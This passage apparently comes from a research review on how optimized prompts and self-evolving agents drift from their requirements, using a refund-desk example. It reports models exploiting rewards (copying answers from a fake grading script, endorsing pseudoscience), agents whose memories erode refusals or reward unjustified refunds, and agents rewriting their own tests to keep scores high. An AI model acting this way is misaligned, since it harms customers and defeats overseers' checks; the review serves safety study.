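Some deletions left text that still encouraged exploitation. In the task with hints, the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model more likely to copy an answer from a fake grading script. In the task with mistaken beliefs, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. A reviewer could mistake either instruction for harmless advice on role or style. Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful person would notice such leftovers, but they didn't test this.

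An optimizer also doesn't need to add instructions for what the model already does. Even before optimization, the model often left out the self-criticism in an early version of the word-chain task, so the evolved prompt would not necessarily mention it. At the refund desk, the seed prompt already produces 3 early promises in 100 chats, and no sentence in it explains them.

The experiment also concerns strategies that the reward strongly encouraged. When a clause disappears by accident, the evolved prompt contains no strategy that would reveal the loss, so reviewers have to compare the prompt with the seed to find what is missing.

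### Predicting behavior from a prompt

Noticing a suspicious line is easier than predicting what a whole prompt will do. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predict how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy. The researchers compared these predictions with scores computed from the internal activity of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, as it processed each prompt.

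People's predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyze, so they had some idea of how prompts differed. But their average prediction was significantly off for 11 of those traits. Compared with the scores, they overestimated honesty and empathy and underestimated sycophancy. A reviewer with the same optimism would be inclined to approve a prompt that sounds kind.

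This is direct evidence about predicting behavior from prompts, but it has important limits. The scores are predictions of the chatbot's behavior, not measurements of its replies. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that converting people's coarse ratings to the scores' scale may have made the errors look larger. The participants were members of the public judging their own prompts, while a company would probably use reviewers who know the task.

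About half the participants also saw a chart of the predicted traits before they chatted. They trusted their chatbot more than the others did (5.60 versus 5.13 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't revise their prompts more often, and the traits of their final chatbots were no different. A tool that helps people review prompts could likewise increase their confidence without improving their decisions.

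People can also credit an edit for a change that happened by chance. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), students often added detail to a prompt hoping it would work better, but in eight attempts a student succeeded by running the same prompt again. The students were beginners using an older model, but the same mistake is possible when people compare paired replies. Showing them several replies from each prompt would reduce the risk.

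Experience with prompts may not transfer well between tasks either. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) examined about 20,000 records of optimized prompts and found that the relationship between types of edit and accuracy differed between groups of tasks. A reviewer who has learned which edits help with math problems may therefore misjudge edits to a prompt for handling refunds.

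Even a perfect reader of the prompt would miss some drift, because a rule can lose its effect while its wording stays the same, as the question-answering and film-review experiments showed.

### Reviewers who change their minds

Reading paired replies can change what a reviewer wants. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this with EvalGen, a tool that builds on SPADE, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). EvalGen suggests criteria for a model's outputs and generates several possible checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, a person grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those grades.

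Nine practitioners experienced in building on language models tried the tool on the task of extracting up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. As they graded outputs, they added criteria for kinds of failure they hadn't expected and reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift." For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

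Some disagreements became visible only through examples. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the tool to ignore "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the hashtag character, so it matched only the second participant's grades.

Nine people working on one task can't show how often this happens, and the sessions were short. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. If so, the review partly determines the true reward $J$, so a team can't write $J$ down completely at the start and then measure every later prompt against it.

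This makes drift harder to recognize, because two different kinds of revision look much the same to an outsider. Some revisions express a requirement that people had all along, as when the refund team realizes that it wants replies to name the relevant rule. Others lower the standard to fit the model's output. After reading 30 replies such as "This looks eligible, so you should have your money soon," a manager may start to find them acceptable.

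A team can at least avoid changing the standard halfway through a comparison. Let $J_1$ be the reviewer's standard before seeing the new replies and $J_2$ the standard afterward. The improvement from the reference prompt $p_0$ to the candidate $p$ is then

$$J_2(p)-J_2(p_0), \quad\text{not}\quad J_2(p)-J_1(p_0).$$

The reviewer has to regrade the old prompt's replies whenever a criterion changes. Hiding which prompt produced each reply would make it harder for the reviewer to adjust the criterion to favor the new prompt. For a firm rule such as the refund ban, someone other than the reviewer should also approve the change, and the team should then update its held-out checks to match.

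### Long prompts and tired readers

Optimized prompts can contain a lot of text that makes little difference. For one question-answering benchmark in *ESPO*, GEPA's prompt had 2,845 characters, while a competing optimizer reached comparable accuracy with 1,008. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that makes prompts easier to read by removing parts that don't contribute to the reward. On the refund desk, this method would probably also remove the ban, since it doesn't help the score. The shop could use the shortened prompt to find out what drives the score but shouldn't deploy it.

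Limiting the form of each edit also makes review easier. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes an optimizer for personal comment filters that involves the user throughout. Each prompt consists of a general description, short rules for what to catch and what to let through, and a few examples. The optimizer groups similar mistakes and proposes adding or changing a rule, and the user chooses among the proposals.

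Sixteen social media users each labeled 200 comments and then refined a filter over three rounds. ProTeGi, an earlier automatic optimizer, also ran for three rounds from the same starting filter. All 16 users preferred to be involved, and they rated the edits from their own rounds as easier to understand than ProTeGi's and the resulting filters as more effective. On 100 test comments, however, accuracy was essentially the same, at 63.8% with human involvement and 63.0% without it.

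The participants may have fixed the mistakes that mattered most to them, which average accuracy would barely reflect. They had also labeled the test comments before refining their filters, and at least one person changed some labels while refining, so the test may have penalized filters that matched people's later views. But helping to refine the filters may also have made participants think better of them. They also found the process fairly demanding, and each had only one filter to refine.

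Attention is likely to be a bigger problem for someone who reviews prompts every month. Some of EvalGen's users graded continuously for up to ten minutes, while others stopped after ten outputs. This is only indirect evidence, because they were grading outputs instead of looking for harmful edits.

None of these studies measured how often a reviewer finds a harmful change planted in a long prompt. A team can test its own reviewers by deleting a clause from one prompt, adding a narrow definition to another, and mixing both with ordinary candidates. The team would need many such tests to be confident in a reviewer, because someone who finds all ten planted changes could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, by the calculation used earlier for clean test results. Placing some changes late in a long session would also show whether attention declines.

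### Recording why a prompt changed

Reviewers can judge an edit more easily if they know why earlier versions were written as they were, but software projects rarely record this. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Developers there submit each batch of changes, called a commit, with a short message.

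Only 204 of the 931 commit messages, or 21.9%, mentioned the change to the prompt. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts," so only 62 messages, less than 7% of the total, gave any specific information about what had changed or why. If the refund ban disappeared from one of these projects, a new employee would usually be unable to tell whether someone had removed it on purpose.

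These figures come from prompts that people wrote, in data ending in August 2024, so they don't describe automatic optimizers. An optimizer can easily save every version and score, but a note such as "the score rose by 13 points" is hardly more useful to a later reviewer than "Tweak prompts." A useful record would state which requirements the edit affects, which replies the reviewer read, and who accepted any change in what the assistant is allowed to do.

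A prompt change may not have the effect its developers intended, even when they documented that intention. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun prompts from 101 projects that had documented their changes, but only seven had suitable tests or example inputs. The model's responses changed as intended in four of the seven, didn't change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are a good reason to store paired replies alongside the explanation.

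### Choosing which versions to review

A team can review every serious candidate, only the version it plans to deploy, or only the passages that automatic checks flag. In one comparison in *Explore More, Validate Less*, GEPA fully validated 30 prompts, which is a rough guide to how many serious candidates a run produces. Suppose the refund desk needs 20 minutes to review a prompt and its paired replies, and the checks flag six passages in the final prompt that take two minutes each to review.

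| What a person reviews | Time per run | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Every serious candidate | 10 hours | Harmful edits that a tired reader overlooks |
| The version for deployment | 20 minutes | When and why a requirement disappeared |
| Flagged passages only | 12 minutes | Any change that the checks miss |

A person who reviews every candidate spends most of the time on prompts that no customer will see. The main advantage is that they can stop a bad search early, for example when the third candidate drops the ban and all later ones would descend from it.

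Reviewing only flagged passages works well only if the flags are accurate. Tafreshipour and colleagues had a language model look for prompt changes that introduced contradictions. It flagged 205 of the 1,262 changes, and human reviewers confirmed 15. One of the 15 reduced the amount of code to write at a time from 400 lines to 150 but left a later instruction to "Generate the next 400 lines." The reviewers didn't check the unflagged changes for contradictions, so the number the model missed is unknown. Newer models would probably raise fewer false alarms.

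If the checks flag a share $s$ of harmful changes and the reviewer recognizes a share $h$ of those, the process catches a share $s\,h$ of all harmful changes. With $s=0.8$ and $h=0.9$, it catches 72%. Reading the whole prompt is better if the reviewer would find more than 72% without the flags. For a single prompt that will handle thousands of chats, the shop can reasonably do both, starting with the flagged passages and then reading the rest.

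The shop also needs to decide what happens after a rejection. Suppose that 10 of the 30 candidates promise refunds early, that these 10 have the highest scores, and that the reviewer misses the problem in each with a probability of 10%. If the shop works down the ranking until the reviewer approves a prompt, the chance that it deploys one of the 10 is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

Reviewing all 30 and deploying the highest scorer that passes gives the same result. The calculation treats each miss as independent, so it overstates the risk for a reviewer who catches the trick once and then looks for it everywhere. But the candidates that get through will tend to be those with the most subtly worded promises. So when a reviewer rejects the top candidate for making early promises, the shop should correct the score or add a check for such promises and then rerun the search, instead of moving on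 to the next prompt in the ranking.

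## Do the safeguards hold when an agent keeps rewriting its own instructions?

An optimizer like GEPA produces a final prompt that people can read and test before customers encounter it. Some agents never reach a final prompt because they revise their prompts, notes or workflows while they work. Suppose the refund assistant writes a note after each chat and reads the most relevant notes before the next one. Even if the shop has locked the seed prompt, the assistant keeps adding text that affects its behavior.

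When an assistant keeps rewriting its own instructions, several conditions that the safeguards relied on no longer hold. Reviewers have no final version to approve, since the assistant may write a new rule an hour after a review. Customers' requests change with the seasons, so last month's test cases may no longer resemble this month's chats. The feedback comes from the assistant's own work, including chats that its earlier mistakes influenced. Later notes build on earlier ones, so an error can spread into rules that don't identify its source.

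*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, describes how legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent gives it broader scope or more authority. At the refund desk, the assistant might store a true record: "A manager approved a refund for this customer's cracked mug." It could later summarize the record as "Managers approve refunds for broken items," and then turn the summary into the instruction "Tell customers with broken items that their refund is approved." That instruction breaks the ban on early promises, although each step looks like routine editing.

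### Memories and workflows that weakened safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their own memory, workflow, tools or model weights. The memory and workflow results are the most relevant here because those changes don't alter the model itself.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and condensed its experience into written strategies. In the workflow experiment, an optimizer rearranged the model calls of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B over 20 rounds to raise its score on programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write harmful code.

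| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Both mitigations were short additions to a prompt. One told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and the other told part of the workflow to pay attention to safety. Each restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

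The optimized workflow generated three answers independently and combined them, a change that would be hard to catch in review because it looks harmless. The combining step could favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request might also be the most dangerous one. Unlike the exploitative prompts that Biddulph and Carroll repaired, this workflow had no suspicious instruction to delete.

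Shao and colleagues ran another memory experiment that closely resembles the refund desk. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed such shortcuts against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of them did. The histories were designed to mislead, so the result shows how susceptible the models were but doesn't estimate how often real agents would go wrong.

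They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built its own memory. Its behavior on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was a single scenario with few test requests, but it shows that one rewarded mistake can make an agent much less safe.

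Retraining weights caused a more gradual decline in safety. Every model trained on its own generated data became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Unlike written instructions, weights can't be repaired by deleting a sentence, and these results don't show how written instructions drift.

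### Why harmless experience can do harm

An agent can become less safe even without a misleading history. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless web or household tasks. All seven then carried out harmful requests more often on each of three benchmarks, even though their weights hadn't changed.

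The memories also made the prompts longer, and the added length alone could have affected behavior. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that succeeded.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
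| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase. Records of completed tasks show how to act, but rarely when to stop. Some of the increase reflects competence rather than reduced caution, because the memories sometimes just helped a model produce output in a usable format. On household tasks, this explained up to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe responses that Zhao and colleagues examined.

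None of the models regained its original level of safety as it gathered more experience, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. Memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. Similarly, if the refund desk saved many examples of the assistant declining to promise money, the assistant might make fewer such promises but become reluctant to explain the policy at all.

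### Testing each revision before adoption

A team can require each revision to pass a test before the agent adopts it. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes such a procedure for Kicker, a personal health assistant. The procedure runs the current and proposed instructions on the same cases, attempts a repair if the proposal fails, and keeps the current version if nothing passes.

In one experiment, the Kicker team gave three models two deliberately risky edits, such as pressure to clear the inbox and share requested details. The procedure rejected 20 of 21 update attempts, 12 for risk and 8 for poor usefulness. Adopting the edits directly would have raised Qwen3-14B's violations from 21 in 140 test runs to 39 with one edit and 55 with the other. But all 21 attempts started from the same two edits, and each experiment lasted at most two rounds, so the results don't show whether the safeguards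 would hold over months of self-revision. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Luna, a handwritten rule about the owner's authority and the automated repair both eliminated violations.

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tests miss improvements. Their agents learned from a series of simulated trading tasks, and the researchers tested a frozen copy of each agent's notes after every update. Requiring updates to pass checks for improvement and regression cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The checks agreed with results on unseen tasks only 56% of the time, slightly less than without the safeguards. They reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer updates rather than by selecting better ones.

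Results from the same benchmark give reason to doubt that limiting edits protects earlier knowledge. SkillOpt, which caps the number of edits, had the largest average loss of earlier ability after three unrelated updates. It lost ability slightly less often than an agent that learned nothing, but its losses in the worst tenth of runs averaged 12.7 points on the benchmark's scale, compared with 7.5 for that agent.

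Agents can also keep rules they should discard. When Lin and colleagues reversed a pattern the agents had learned, no method reliably revised the old rule. If the refund desk extended its return window from 30 days to 60, an assistant might keep following notes written under the old policy.

Repeated revision can also change a rule back and forth. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent whose rule for extracting numbers from documents first moved toward keeping units such as "mg," then toward dropping units already stated in the question, and then changed again for currency. Another agent's instructions grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for individual spreadsheet cells.

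Waiting before making a change permanent may prevent some of this. In *MedRSI* (2026), a medical agent created a tool that improved accuracy by 6.1 points on the patient group where it was discovered. A version of the system without a waiting period adopted the tool at once, and within four rounds the mistake had influenced further development. *MedRSI* concerns tools rather than instructions, but a shop could similarly keep a new note on trial until it has helped in several different weeks.

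### When every accepted step makes things worse

An agent can pass a test after every update and still end up worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that each update can raise a score measured under a time limit while lowering the number of tasks the agent eventually solves. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update makes it fast enough to solve one more task within the limit, but unable to solve a different one at all. After five updates, its score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from ten to five.

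Letting the agent write its own tests adds another weakness. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent rewrote both its behavior and its tests. An agent can keep scoring well on such tests while its performance on sealed tasks declines, and the experiment found fewer regressions when an external check decided which changes to accept. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that modifies its own code, raised a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Attackers can also target the feedback an optimizer receives. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that corrupted feedback steered prompt optimizers toward harmful behavior more effectively than corrupted queries did.

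### Choosing a reference that can change

All these tests need a version to compare against. Suppose the shop decides that refunds under $20 no longer need a person's approval. If the seed stays the reference, the tests will flag correct replies about small refunds as violations. But if every accepted version automatically becomes the new reference, the tests can miss an assistant that gradually starts promising larger refunds, because each version will look similar to the one before it.

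In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, a 2026 paper on agent skills, a language model checks that a revised skill doesn't delete, weaken or contradict useful rules without justification. An accepted revision automatically replaces the current skill and becomes the starting point for the next round, so small changes can accumulate, as they can when an edit limit restarts at every step. *Safe Personal RSI* also compares each proposal with the current version, but it sets a fixed ceiling on risk too, so the measured risk can't rise indefinitely.

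There are several ways to let the reference change without losing track of the original, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Versioned references | A mathematical bound and a simulation, without a real agent |
| Approval by a named person | Available in working software, but apparently no measurement of how much drift it prevents |
| Periodic tests against the first version | Used by researchers to measure drift, but apparently not tested as a way to stop it in a deployed agent |
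| Rollback | Tested in several experiments, which often found effects that remained |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the most precise account of versioned references. An update must improve on the current version in at least one main objective, but its protected abilities are compared with a stable reference. Replacing that reference requires a separate "bridge test" that compares the new reference with the old one.

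Let $Q(A)$ be the share of chats in which version $A$ makes no early promise. If each version may be worse than its reference by at most $\epsilon$, and the reference $A^{(k+1)}$ may be worse than $A^{(k)}$ by at most $\rho_k$, then after $K$ replacements

$$Q(A)-Q(A^{(0)})\;\ge\;-\Big(\epsilon+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k\Big).$$

If the shop replaces its reference every month and sets each tolerance to 1 percentage point, the assistant may be up to 13 points worse after a year. Its rate of early promises could rise from 3% to 16% without the assistant failing a test. The shop can use the bound to see how much risk has accumulated, but it still has to limit the total. The bound also holds only if the kinds of chats stay the same, which is unlikely for an assistant in continuous use.

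The tests can require many cases. Suppose the shop protects one requirement, has one main objective and accepts a 5% overall chance of error. If a new version is exactly as good as the reference and the shop tolerates a 5-point drop, Lonkar's planning formula, with the margin split equally, gives about 62,000 test cases and another 250,000 to calibrate the grader. The formula is conservative, so a real test might need far fewer. The hundredth version would need about three times as many cases as the first, because repeated testing increases the chance of a false pass.

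Calibration matters because an update can change how a grader responds. In Lonkar's simulation, each of 3,000 runs contained ten candidates, about half of them harmful. When the grader overrated the candidates enough, a test without calibration accepted a harmful candidate in 2,997 runs, while the calibrated test accepted none. About three runs would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so the uncalibrated test failed in almost every run that had one.

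Requiring a person's approval can separate a deliberate change of purpose from drift. In *EvoAgent* (2026), an agent can infer changes to a user's profile from repeated conversations, but these take effect only after the user confirms them. Agents can also propose changes to skills but cannot write them directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human review of new skills in fields such as finance and healthcare. But someone who had to approve every note would quickly face the attention problems described earlier. The refund assistant could therefore save order details by itself but hold any note about what it may tell customers until the manager approves it. Summaries should be treated the same way, because summarizing can turn a record into a rule.

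Testing against the first approved version prevents losses from accumulating unnoticed when a requirement hasn't changed. If the shop changes its approval policy for small refunds, the manager can update the test cases for those refunds and leave the rest alone. The tests should be frequent and run on a copy of the assistant's notes, as Lin and colleagues did, so that the assistant can't learn from them. If the assistant handles 500 chats a day and the shop tests it weekly, a harmful note will affect 1,750 chats on average before the next test. At the promising rewrite's rate of 38 early promises per 100 chats, the assistant would make about 665 early promises in that time.

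### What rollback leaves behind

Restoring an earlier version after a failed test requires choosing which one. *MemSkill* (2026) automatically returns to the saved set of skills with the best score if an update does worse. On the refund desk, this could make drift permanent. If the prompt that promises refunds early has the best score, a corrected prompt will score lower, and the system will undo the correction.

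Restoring the prompt may also leave its effects in memory. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive and let it store memories from users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. On five tasks, a model judge's rating of the decisive style had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, and it fell only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was

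$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68.$$

The experiment was very small. In a follow-up with two other models, responses also stayed different after the description was restored, but the stored memories were generic technical questions and answers. The follow-up had no condition that restored the description and cleared the memory, so the difference could have come just from the extra text in the prompt.

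Deleting a bad note may not help if the agent has already used it elsewhere. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record made no difference, because its content survived in the agent's summary, plan and cached data. A method that tracked where information came from removed these traces as completely as a full reset did, while recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235. The Kicker team deleted a travel itinerary from an assistant's memory, but an entry reappeared after 11 minutes of inactivity because the original messages and conversation history were still available. The refund desk would therefore need to record which chats and earlier notes contributed to each rule, and remove everything derived from a bad one.

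Some changes are difficult to reverse even with good records. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model propose changes to an agent's prompts, tools, files and other settings across 600 tasks. Of the 478 changes that did what the task required, 197 failed a test of whether the agent could restore its previous state. Ordinary attempts at repair fixed none of them. The initial recovery commands could reverse simple settings and prompts, but most of the failures needed additional commands for things such as files and network connections. With those commands, an automated procedure could reverse 191 of the 197.

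*Exo* (2026) can restore an agent's code, stored state and working environment separately, but by default it checks only that new code builds before activating it. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) deliberately introduces regressions into robot skills to test both acceptance checks and rollback. Neither approach can reverse what an agent has already done outside its own system. If the refund assistant has told 665 customers that their money is coming, the shop will still have to contact them after restoring every file.
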